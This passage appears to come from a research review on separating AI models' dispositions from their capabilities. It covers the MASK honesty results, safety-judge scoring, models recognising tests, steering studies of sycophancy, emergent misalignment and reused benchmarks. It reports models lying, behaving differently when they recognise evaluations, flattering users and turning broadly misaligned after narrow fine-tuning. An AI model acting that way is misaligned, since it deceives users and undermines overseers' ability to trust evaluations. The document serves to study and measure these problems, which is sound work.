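Llama 3.2 1B lied least often of all the models, but mostly because it seldom had a belief or gave a clear answer. In the clear cases, it lied about half the time, more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most capable models in the study.

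Ignorance explains only part of the relation between capability and lying. Across the 32 models with detailed results, accuracy has a rank correlation of about 0.55 with the overall rate of lying and 0.49 with the rate among clear cases. When Ren and colleagues repeated their analysis without the no-belief examples, honesty still fell with compute, though less steeply. It had no correlation with compute when they also applied a stricter rule, under which a model counts as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts.

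The objection about different questions applies here too. Ren and colleagues suggest that larger models tend to lie about the additional facts they know, but those facts may be easier to lie about. An obscure statistic, for instance, might be easier to misstate than a famous date. If so, a larger model could lie more often overall without being more willing to lie about any given fact.

When Ren and colleagues released MASK, they described honesty as distinct from capabilities and not highly correlated with them. The correlation of −0.60 between compute and honesty supports this only weakly, since it implies that compute accounts for about 36% of the variance in honesty ranks. The comparison between Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B is better evidence. The two models were almost equally accurate, but Grok 2 lied more than twice as often, a difference far too large to be sampling error.

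The scoring also counts a model as evasive rather than dishonest if it misleads people by leaving out important facts, and more skilful models might exploit this gap. In a forum discussion, Ren and colleagues explained that MASK measures only false statements, so an entirely evasive model should count as never lying.

### Sensitivity and threshold

In some safety tests, a model sorts cases into two kinds, such as safe and unsafe. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, separates sensitivity, which is how well the model tells the two kinds apart, from the response threshold, which is how much evidence of danger it takes for the model to answer "unsafe".

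To estimate them, researchers need the hit rate (the share of unsafe cases that the model calls unsafe) and the false-alarm rate (the share of safe cases that it calls unsafe). The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. Then:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

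The two invented models below have the same sensitivity but different thresholds.

| | Wary model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Sensitivity | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Threshold | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| F1, if 52.7% of cases are unsafe | 0.73 | 0.61 |

R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe conduct in agents' records, uses F1 as its official score. F1 combines the hit rate with precision, the share of "unsafe" answers that are right. Correctly recognising a safe case raises F1 only by avoiding a false alarm, so F1 tends to reward a low threshold for answering "unsafe". Balanced accuracy gives the two invented models the same score.

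Wang and colleagues show how far this can go. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a hit rate of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

This beats five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent and the program's balanced accuracy is only 0.5, the same as guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, more than any other model, but missed many unsafe ones and had an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 4% of the safe records, yet its published figures also imply an F1 of about 0.70. The two models therefore look alike on F1, even though o3-mini is much better at telling safe records from unsafe ones, with a balanced accuracy of 0.76 compared with 0.52 for Llama.

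On R-Judge, balanced accuracy rises with general capability, which suggests that sensitivity is mostly a skill. As with refusals, the threshold is more likely to be a disposition. But a model may change its threshold when the instructions change or when unsafe cases seem more common, so researchers need to check that it is stable. The formulas assume that the evidence for safe and unsafe cases follows bell curves of equal width. If that is wrong, differences in threshold can affect the estimate of sensitivity.

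A benchmark that contains only harmful requests cannot distinguish a model that recognises harm from one that refuses everything, so refusal tests need matching tests of over-refusal that use harmless requests.

If a model gives each case a graded score instead of a yes or no, researchers can measure sensitivity without choosing a threshold. They usually use AUROC (the AUC in Desai and colleagues' analysis), on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

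### Recognising a test

Language models can also distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model in the study scored higher than its older ones.

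All 12 models were well above chance, but the exact figures depend on the transcripts. Every model tended to judge conversations with Claude to be more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini. In a separate analysis of real conversations, which model wrote the responses accounted for 11.25% of the variance in how much the conversations looked like tests.

The ability to recognise tests can make conduct appear to depend on capability when it does not. Suppose two models misbehave in 20% of real situations and unrecognised tests, but in only 5% of the tests they recognise. If the weaker model recognises 20% of tests and the stronger one 80%, they will misbehave in 17% and 8% of tests respectively. The stronger model looks safer, although the two behave identically with real users. As Li and colleagues point out, a model might instead behave worse in a simulation because it concludes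 that its actions have no consequences.

It is less clear how often models act on recognising a test. Li and colleagues asked models directly, so they measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether models do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes mixed evidence. In one experiment, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. In another, on openly available reasoning models, similar changes had little or no effect on the models' answers.

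Evaluators already treat models' recognition of tests as a serious problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

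Scoring rules cannot easily correct for a model recognising that it is being tested. MASK avoids placeholder names such as "John Doe" because they might reveal that a prompt is artificial. Li and colleagues recommend publishing how recognisable each benchmark is alongside its results. That would show readers which scores to treat with caution, but not whether those scores are too high or too low.

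## Can training change a disposition and leave capability unchanged?

Better scoring can reduce the effect of capability on a behavioural test, but it cannot show whether a model's behaviour could change while its capability stayed the same. To find out, researchers measure both in one model, alter the behaviour, and measure both again. This tests the causal claim more directly than comparing different models does, because the two versions have the same size, developer and original training.

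Researchers alter behaviour in three main ways. They can give the model instructions, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did, although a model told to be cautious may only be playing a part. They can fine-tune the model by training it further on a small set of examples. Or they can steer it by changing its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. To steer a model towards flattery, they find a direction (a pattern of changes in those numbers that goes with flattery) and add it while the model is writing.

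### What counts as a pass

The change in behaviour should be large compared with the effect of a suitable control. A good control for fine-tuning is the same training with well-behaved answers, and for steering it is a random direction of the same size. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used the random-direction control in a study of sycophancy. It also swapped the order of the answer options, because steering might simply make a model more likely to answer "Agree".

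Capability should change little, and the measurement must be precise enough to show this. Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions before and after the intervention, and 50 answers change from right to wrong while 50 change from wrong to right. The score stays the same, but the standard error of the change is about √(50 + 50)/1,000, or 1 percentage point, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +2 points. With 200 questions and 10 changes each way, the interval would be −4.4 to +4.4, and the data could not rule out a loss of 4 points. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss they would tolerate, then check that the interval excludes any larger loss.

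The capability tests must also run with the intervention at full strength. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that a method for steering personality preserved MMLU scores. However, the method adjusts the steering strength for each question, and on MMLU that strength was near zero. This protects performance, but it means the scores provide little evidence of how steering affects a model's knowledge.

The new behaviour should also appear in tests that the researchers did not use to produce it. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), steering two models towards refusal had a clear effect on multiple-choice questions. When the models wrote their own answers, the effect was close to zero and both intervals included zero. Steering had changed how the models answered multiple-choice questions, but not how readily they refused.

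A failed attempt to change a disposition without changing capability is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the method may be at fault. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) examined 53 traits in two open models and found that steering controlled some much better than others. A trait that resists steering might still respond to fine-tuning.

### Separating kinds of sycophancy

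*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three behaviours can change separately. Sycophantic agreement means repeating a user's incorrect claim, and genuine agreement means repeating a correct one. Sycophantic praise means flattering the user, for example by calling a mathematics professor brilliant for working out 18 − 12. The main experiments used only arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model reliably answered correctly when nobody expressed an opinion. A question qualified if the correct answer was at least 2.7 times as probable as any other and appeared in at least 40 of 50 attempts.

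The researchers found each direction by subtraction. They averaged the activations at the end of responses that showed a behaviour, then subtracted the average for responses that did not:

direction *w* = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

To steer a model, they added α*w* to the activation *h* in one layer. α sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the behaviour. The table shows the effects in percentage points, averaged over all the layers they tried.

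| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
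| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The results for praise are good evidence that flattery and agreement can change separately. The results for sycophantic and genuine agreement are less clear. Before steering, the models agreed with nearly every correct claim and almost no incorrect ones, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. With those starting rates, steering could appear to change one kind of agreement without the other even if a model had only a single tendency to agree. Strengthening that tendency would raise sycophantic agreement while genuine agreement stayed near its maximum, and weakening it would lower genuine agreement while sycophantic agreement stayed near zero.

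A harder test based on TruthfulQA avoids this problem because both agreement rates could rise or fall. Before steering, Qwen3 30B agreed with a false claim in 49.8% of its responses and with a true one in 6.2%. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered agreement with false claims to 45.3% and with true claims only to 6.0%. Steering towards genuine agreement raised agreement with true claims to 9.1% and with false claims only to 50.7%. These results support a separation between the two kinds of agreement, but the effects were small even though the steering was eight times as strong as in the main experiment.

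The evidence from longer conversations is mixed. On a benchmark in which users keep pressing a false belief, the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. But the two directions produced similar increases in the number of times the model changed its position, 0.14 and 0.10. Vennemeyer and colleagues also derived these directions from responses to the same benchmark, so this experiment did not test whether the original directions transfer.

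In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering Llama 3 8B along a standard sycophancy direction appeared to work when the researchers tested only for sycophancy, but it also reduced agreement with true statements. The model represented these two kinds of agreement differently, yet the steering affected both. The two studies are compatible, because a behaviour can be separable even if a particular steering method fails to separate it.

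Neither result shows that sycophancy is separate from general capability. Vennemeyer and colleagues filtered out questions the model could not answer, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for their main results. But they do not report general capability benchmarks before and after steering. Their study is evidence that the word "sycophancy" covers behaviours with different causes.

### Persona vectors

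Chen and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to character traits and called the resulting directions persona vectors. For sycophancy, they compared a model's activations under instructions to be sycophantic with its activations under the opposite instructions. Later studies of personality steering have also measured capability. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that two 8-billion-parameter models kept nearly the same scores on MMLU when steered, while their scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, changed slightly. Both tests are multiple-choice, so they would miss damage to longer reasoning or writing.

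*The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a wider set of tests. Its direction separates a model's usual assistant character from the other characters it can play. The method changes an activation only if it falls too far from the assistant end, in which case it raises it to a fixed minimum. The researchers tested this on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. Without the intervention, such prompts produced harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model.

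In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the method reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four capability benchmarks, which covered following instructions (541 problems), general knowledge (1,400), mathematics (1,000) and emotional intelligence (171). This nearly shows that the method can change a disposition and leave capability unchanged, but the researchers tried many settings and selected the one with the best results on these same tests. That setting may have done well partly by luck, so the result needs confirming on new questions. The minimum may also need resetting for each language, because *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that values calibrated in English did not transfer to other languages.

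A direction that controls a behaviour may not be what normally produces it. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) steered Qwen2.5 7B with the persona vector for sycophancy, which lowered its average sycophancy score from 80 to 39 out of 100. They also compared the model's responses when instructions asked for sycophancy with its responses when instructions discouraged it. Changing only the activations along the persona vector accounted for less than a third of the difference between the two sets of responses. Two models could therefore differ in sycophancy for reasons that have little to do with the direction that steers it.

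Steering may also change other dispositions even when it leaves capability unchanged. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three small models. Steering aimed at refusal, hallucination or bias worsened social behaviours such as sycophancy by as much as 76%. Removing refusals lowered scores on everyday moral judgements by up to 26%. These results weaken the idea that each score in a behavioural profile can be changed independently of the others.

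A model also needs some minimum competence before it has any disposition to steer. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for persona vectors in copies of a model saved during pretraining. The researchers could not extract any from the earliest copies, because those copies wrote incoherent text or could not yet express the trait.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change behaviour far outside its subject. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

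Training on bad examples could also damage a model, so that it gives harmful answers through incompetence. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) note that the original researchers found little loss on some standard benchmarks, but that few studies have checked capability more broadly. They also found that the misalignment rate for the same responses ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and the cutoff. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, 4.5% to 5.9% of its coherent responses counted as misaligned.

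Small effects are therefore hard to interpret, but some effects are much larger. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on medicine, finance or sports.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a much more thorough test. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets, and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They excluded questions on the same subject as the training data. If *r* is the rate of misbehaviour before training and *r′* the rate after, the shift is

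Δ = (*r′* − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% is half of the possible increase, so Δ = 0.5. The researchers measured capability with ARC-Challenge, school mathematics problems and a test of following instructions. The table shows averages over the thirteen datasets, with the last two columns in percentage points.

| Model | Average shift in misbehaviour | Change in capability | Change in share of coherent responses |
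|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Six of the eight models kept their capability scores within two points, and four of those six still misbehaved much more often. Ministral's result is harder to interpret because the model also lost the most capability. The clearest case is a dataset of sycophantic answers. Across the eight models, training on it shifted behaviours other than sycophancy by an average of 0.33, while mathematics and instruction-following scores each rose by nearly two points.

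Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on correct or harmless answers, nearly always to the same prompts as the bad training. Loss of capability should matter most for the four behaviours they scored against a reference answer, such as hallucination (stating falsehoods). On these, the average shift was 0.26 after the bad training and −0.02 after the control training. The two groups' capability scores differed by 1.5 points, which is too little to explain the difference in shift. One control model, Ministral, was an exception. It shifted by 0.28 after training on secure code, which may mean that training on code in general affected it.

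The fall in coherence is a more serious complication. Qwen3-8B gained a point on the capability benchmarks, but the share of its responses that were coherent fell by 26.5 points. The researchers excluded incoherent responses when they scored misbehaviour, but a model that produces more of them has lost some ability to write a useful answer, even if it can still solve mathematics problems. The claim that capability was unchanged therefore holds on the benchmarks but is doubtful for writing. The study also trained each combination only once, so its intervals do not include the variation between training runs.

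The eight misbehaviours mostly shifted together. After the researchers removed the average effect of each dataset, one component accounted for 77.5% of the variance in the shifts, and a second, mainly deception, accounted for 9.8%. The first component may reflect a general tendency to misbehave that the training changes, or it may reflect how strongly fine-tuning affected each model. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any of the behaviours, possibly because the training method adjusted only some parts of its unusual design. Including models that the training hardly affected makes all eight behaviours correlate, even if they have separate causes.

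### From one model to many

A successful intervention shows that a behaviour can change within one model while capability stays the same, but not that existing models differ in that behaviour independently of capability. Suppose three companies' models have capability scores of 40, 60 and 80 and honesty scores of 50, 70 and 90. A researcher fine-tunes the strongest model so that its honesty falls to 50 while its capability stays at 80. Training has changed honesty separately from capability in that model, but capability still predicts honesty perfectly among the three models the companies released. The correlation is weaker among real models, as the differences between companies' models of similar capability suggest, but an experiment on a single model cannot measure it.

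Conversely, a strong correlation across models does not mean that the link will survive an intervention. The figures from Domingues and colleagues are an example if model size stands in for capability. Before fine-tuning, larger models hallucinated less, with a rank correlation of −0.93 between size and hallucination rate. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, had a rate of 18%, and the smallest, Gemma-3-4B, had 46%. Fine-tuning raised Llama's rate to an average of just over 51%, higher than the untouched Gemma's, although Llama lost only 1.7 points of capability. Across all eight models, the correlation between size and hallucination weakened to −0.43, and excluding Ministral does not change it.

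Size is only a rough proxy for capability, and eight models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. The change in Llama is stronger evidence because it comes from comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning. Predictions of its hallucination rate based on its size or its nearly unchanged benchmark scores would have been badly wrong after the fine-tuning. Anyone can download an open model and train it further, so a correlation among the versions developers release may not hold among the versions people use.

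## How do reused benchmarks make old information look new?

Researchers who study behavioural scores repeatedly use the same limited set of benchmarks, judges and models. Reuse saves money and makes results easier to compare. But two scores may agree because they are based on the same questions or come from the same judge, and two studies may agree because they tested the same models. Anyone who counts such agreements as independent evidence will see more traits, or better established ones, than the data support.

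### Shared components

Suppose one company publishes a "safety index" that averages ten tests, and another publishes a "trust index" that also averages ten. Five tests appear in both. All fifteen tests are equally variable and completely unrelated to one another. Each test adds one unit of variance to its index's total, so each total has a variance of 10, and the two totals have five units in common. Their correlation is

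5 / √(10 × 10) = 0.5

The whole correlation between the indices comes from counting five tests in both, so they only appear to support each other. In general, two averages of *n* and *m* unrelated tests with *k* in common correlate at k/√(nm).

Overlap matters less when the tests correlate with each other. If every pair of the fifteen tests correlated at 0.3, the indices would correlate at 0.91, compared with 0.81 if they had no tests in common. Behavioural tests often correlate weakly, so overlap between behavioural indices can mislead more than the same overlap between capability indices.

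The same arithmetic applies to an index and one of its components. With *n* unrelated tests, the correlation is 1/√n, or 0.32 for ten tests. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.90 between its capability index and the benchmarks it compared, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96, and says this is expected because the index uses those benchmarks as inputs. If the index were a simple average of 41 unrelated tests, with every model scored on all of them, inclusion alone would produce a correlation of 0.16. But most models have scores on only a few of the tests, and for models with four scores each, inclusion alone could produce 0.5. Researchers would have to recompute the index without each benchmark, then correlate it with that benchmark, to find out how much of the 0.90 reflects a shared ability.

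Overlaps are easy to miss when one of the benchmarks being compared is itself a collection of benchmarks. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared well-known benchmarks and leaderboards using Kendall's rank correlation, which compares how many pairs of models two tests put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. The Open LLM Leaderboard's highest correlation, 0.81, was with MMLU, which was then one of the six benchmarks that the leaderboard averaged.

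### Copies and subsets

Duplicate tests can produce a large factor even when the distinct tests are unrelated. Suppose a score matrix contains five unrelated tests and a sixth, also unrelated, that appears three times under different names. The matrix has eight columns, each with one unit of variance. The three identical columns form the first component, which has an eigenvalue of 3 and accounts for 3/8 of the variance, or 37.5%. Without the two extra copies, each of the six components would account for one sixth.

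A researcher looking at the loadings would find three tests with different names that all depend perfectly on one factor, and might call it "integrity". Parallel analysis would keep this factor because shuffling the columns breaks the correlation between the copies. With 100 models, shuffled scores would seldom produce an eigenvalue above about 1.7. The copies don't have to be exact, since three reworded versions that correlate at 0.8 would still give an eigenvalue of 2.6.

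Duplicates also change rankings. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected the scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They then added four copies of a single benchmark, re-ranked the models, and repeated this for eight benchmarks. Models moved 5.9 places on average when ranked by their mean standardised score, and 1.9 places when ranked by a method that first adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty. In a separate simulation, fresh measurements reduced the error in estimates of models' abilities, but copies did not.

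Lin and Lin correct for this by comparing the benchmarks' written descriptions and giving less weight to those that resemble many others, which reduced the average movement to 0.6 places. The correction initially backfired when only a quarter of the models had scores on the copies, because models with only the original score got too little weight on that benchmark. Calculating the weights separately for each model solved the problem. Descriptions are still a rough guide to overlap. In a second dataset, their similarity barely predicted which tests' residuals would correlate.

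Shared material is hard to avoid, even in that second dataset. Lin and Lin used BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, to check their method on fresh data, but their original 148 benchmarks included BIG-Bench Hard, whose tasks come from BIG-bench. They acknowledge the overlap.

Shared questions are a particular problem for studies that adjust for capability. Suppose two 100-question tests have 50 questions in common, and all the models have the same true ability. Their scores differ only because each model happens to get some questions right and others wrong. If each model answers the shared questions the same way on both tests, the scores will correlate at about 0.5. Capability did not cause this correlation, so controlling for capability cannot remove it from the residuals, where it looks like a shared disposition.

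Contamination, the leak of test questions into training data, can have the same effect. Suppose two 100-question tests share 20 questions, and half the models were trained on those 20. These models answer all 20 correctly and the others answer 10 correctly, which gives the first group 10 extra points on both tests. If the scores are otherwise unrelated, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the leak produces a correlation of 0.5 between the tests. Models from one company often share training data, so researchers could easily mistake the result for the effect of a company's distinctive approach to safety. They can check for both problems by removing the shared questions from one of the tests and recalculating the correlation.

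### Old tests with new purposes

A test may also be reused unchanged for a new purpose. GPQA, a science test, and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages, both became standard in research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems more knowledgeable than their supervisors. Yet both correlate closely with general capability, at 77.7% and 88.8% respectively in the data of Ren and colleagues, who call the two datasets a "construct redundancy" for capabilities. Neither test was among the twelve in their capability index, so shared components do not inflate these correlations.

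These tests can still be useful for research on oversight if the score changes to fit that purpose. The GPQA paper suggests that the test's difficulty could help researchers find ways for human experts to get truthful information from systems that surpass them. An experiment of that kind would measure how much a particular method of supervision improves the experts' accuracy. A higher GPQA score for the model itself is not evidence that anyone can supervise it better.

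Studies are also hard to compare when they use the same benchmark for different purposes. Ren and colleagues count GPQA as a safety benchmark, while Wang and colleagues use it as half of their capability score. Someone who compared "oversight" from the first study with "capability" from the second would partly be correlating GPQA with itself. The average of two equally variable tests correlates with each of them at 0.71 if the tests are unrelated, and at 0.92 if they correlate with each other at 0.7. TruthfulQA is likewise used as a test of truthfulness in safety research and as one of six tests of reasoning and knowledge in *metabench*, a project to shorten existing benchmarks.

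Winogender, a test of gender bias, can be misused in the same way as the BBQ questions that developers reported as a safety measure. The paper that introduced it warns that it cannot prove a model is unbiased, and Ren and colleagues found that its scores had a 75.6% correlation with capability.

### Shared scorers

If the same judge scores two tests, its preferences affect both sets of scores. If its preference for a model's style accounts for 30% of the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated tests, the scores will correlate at 0.3. The judge may be another language model, but a fixed scoring rule can have the same effect.

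*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) isolates the effect of the scoring rule. GSO and SWE-fficiency both test whether coding agents can make software run faster. GSO counts the tasks on which an agent reaches a reference level, whereas SWE-fficiency uses a form of harmonic averaging. Eight submissions appeared on both leaderboards, and their official rankings correlated at 0.452. Rescoring the same SWE-fficiency outputs with a GSO-style rule raised the correlation to 0.762.

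The reverse exchange, scoring GSO outputs with SWE-fficiency's rule, made the two rankings agree less than the official ones, so a common rule does not always increase agreement. The comparison also covers only eight submissions. One of them moved five places between the official rankings, which accounts for more than half of the sum of squared rank differences behind the correlation of 0.452.

The best check is to save the models' answers and have a different judge score one of the two tests. Wang and colleagues did something close to this for AgentHarm, and its correlation with jailbreak resistance barely fell. They also had alternative graders rescore the outcomes, and the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.97 for blackmail and leaking and 0.98 for jailbreaks. One grader's quirks are therefore an unlikely explanation. Several language models could still share a preference, and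 ruling that out would require human judges or a mechanical scoring rule.

### Reused model panels

A correlation that someone noticed because it was strong will usually be weaker in new data. A researcher who checks 20 independent pairs of unrelated tests across 20 models has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant correlation.

Suppose the researcher finds a correlation of 0.50 in this way, then tests 20 more models. The correlation among the new models will be about zero on average, but across all 40 models it will be about 0.25. This looks like a real but weaker effect, but it comes entirely from the first 20 models, which are where the researcher got the idea.

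Wang and colleagues found a weaker correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks in their combined panel of 40 models than in the original 21. They acknowledge that the combined panel "includes the motivating observations" and that the result is therefore not independent confirmation.

Before testing the last 13 models, they had also predicted that the combined correlation would lie between −0.20 and +0.25, with an interval that excluded the original −0.44. The estimate of −0.16 fell within the predicted range, but its interval included −0.44. Even full success would have been only modest evidence, because they had already seen the results for 27 of the 40 models. Their plans also have no independent timestamps, so they describe all their analyses as exploratory.

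Prior knowledge of the results can also influence how researchers classify tests. Wang and colleagues asked seven language models to sort the four agent benchmarks into tests of blocking harm and tests of recognising risk, without showing them any results. The models agreed with the researchers' classification in 27 of 28 votes. But the researchers acknowledge that they defined the two categories after seeing the results. Blind sorting can show that the labels fit the definitions, but not that someone would have chosen those definitions in advance.

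Separate research groups can also reuse a panel without coordinating, as Kearns and Hardy and colleagues did with the Open LLM Leaderboard, and as *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) did. Researchers can fix this by reporting results for new models separately and choosing those models from developers and base models that were not in the first panel.

### How much do benchmarks repeat one another?

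Even benchmarks with no questions in common can provide much the same information. In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 5,000 models' answers to the 28,632 questions in six popular benchmarks. Using fewer than 3% of the questions, they could estimate each benchmark's full score with a typical error of 1.24 percentage points and the total score with a typical error of 0.58 points. A single factor behind their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the total score.

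The selected questions also count towards the scores they are used to predict, which is a form of shared component. Krumdick and colleagues explain that any method tested this way will reach perfect accuracy once it has seen every question. When they predicted results on tasks that the models had not yet taken, the average error was below 7 points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128. For a fixed number of questions, predictions improved when the questions came from a wider range of tasks, evidently because the added variety provided new information.

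*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports a similar result for whole benchmarks. Its method predicted a hidden half of each model's known scores from the rest. The median error was below 15% of the true score for 35 of 49 benchmarks.

To measure what extra benchmarks add, Lin and Lin ranked models using either ten selected benchmarks or all that were available, then compared each ranking with results on withheld benchmarks. They withheld related benchmarks together so that shared questions could not inflate the correlations. In the larger of two panels, using the full set raised the average rank correlation with the withheld results from 0.765 to 0.802. When they excluded 38 benchmarks with conflicting test settings, the gain fell to 0.024 and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On this evidence, ten selected benchmarks provide most of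 the information about a model's general rank that a much larger collection provides.

These studies don't show that behavioural tests are redundant too, because they mostly cover capability and an average error means little without the spread of the scores. Predicting scores to within 7 points is impressive on a mathematics test where they typically differ from the average by 20 points, but on a sycophancy test where they typically differ by only 7, predicting the average for every model would do just as well.

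*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* found that a small selection of a benchmark's questions agrees better with the full benchmark when the models differ more in performance. A selection that separates weak models from strong ones may therefore fail to separate two strong ones. This matters for studying disposition because differences in disposition are easiest to study among models of similar capability.

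### Choosing what to compare with

Developers of a new benchmark often report its correlation with an established one. They can cite a high correlation as evidence that the new test is valid, or a low one as evidence that it measures something new. Perlitz and colleagues report that the Open LLM Leaderboard's correlation was 0.81 with MMLU, 0.61 with MT-Bench and only 0.36 with Chatbot Arena. Its developers could therefore have presented it as either familiar or novel, depending on which benchmark they compared it with.

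The choice of models matters as much. The correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models compared. Agreement between benchmarks was also lower for models with neighbouring ranks than for models chosen at random. A developer who tests only the leading models is therefore more likely to find that a new benchmark disagrees with the old ones, even if it measures the same ability.

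Finally, whether two tests count as agreeing can depend on the choice of statistic. Ordinary correlations of scores were about 0.2 higher than Kendall correlations for the same data, yet researchers have used cutoffs such as 0.7 or 0.8 without allowing for this difference. Perlitz and colleagues estimated that a Kendall correlation of 0.65 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.77. With a cutoff of 0.7, those two tests would agree by the ordinary correlation but not by the Kendall correlation.

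Perlitz and colleagues recommend comparing a new test with an average of several suitable benchmarks, using at least ten randomly chosen models, and judging its correlation against other benchmarks' correlations instead of a fixed cutoff. Together, these practices reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. The average still needs checking for duplicates, because one that included both MMLU and the Open LLM Leaderboard would count MMLU twice.

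### Showing that a test adds information

Showing that a new behavioural test has incremental validity over a capability index takes four steps:

1. **Trace the questions.** Find out where each question came from, which other tests use it, and who or what scores the answers. Names are a poor guide. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* introduces BenchHub, which describes 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks individually, so that researchers can see what each one contains.
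2. **Rebuild the capability index.** Leave out the new test and any test that shares its questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind Epoch AI's index, says that the results are sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, which is a further reason to try several versions.
3. **Predict an outside outcome for unseen families.** The outcome should come from different questions and a different scorer. Fit the prediction on all model families but one, apply it to the family left out, and repeat for each family. Krumdick and colleagues divided their 65 models at random, which tests predictions for new models, but could leave close relatives on both sides of the division.
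4. **Report the gain.** Compare the errors of a prediction from capability alone with those of a prediction from capability and the new test together.

The last step matters because a test can predict an outcome well and still add almost nothing. Suppose capability correlates with an outcome at 0.6, and two behavioural tests each correlate with it at 0.5. With *r* for the correlations between the outcome *y*, capability *c* and the behavioural test *b*, the share of variance that capability and the test explain together is

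(r_yc² + r_yb² − 2 × r_yc × r_yb × r_bc) / (1 − r_bc²)

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the outcome | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with capability | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Variance explained by capability alone | 36% | 36% |
| Variance explained by capability and the test | 37% | 56% |

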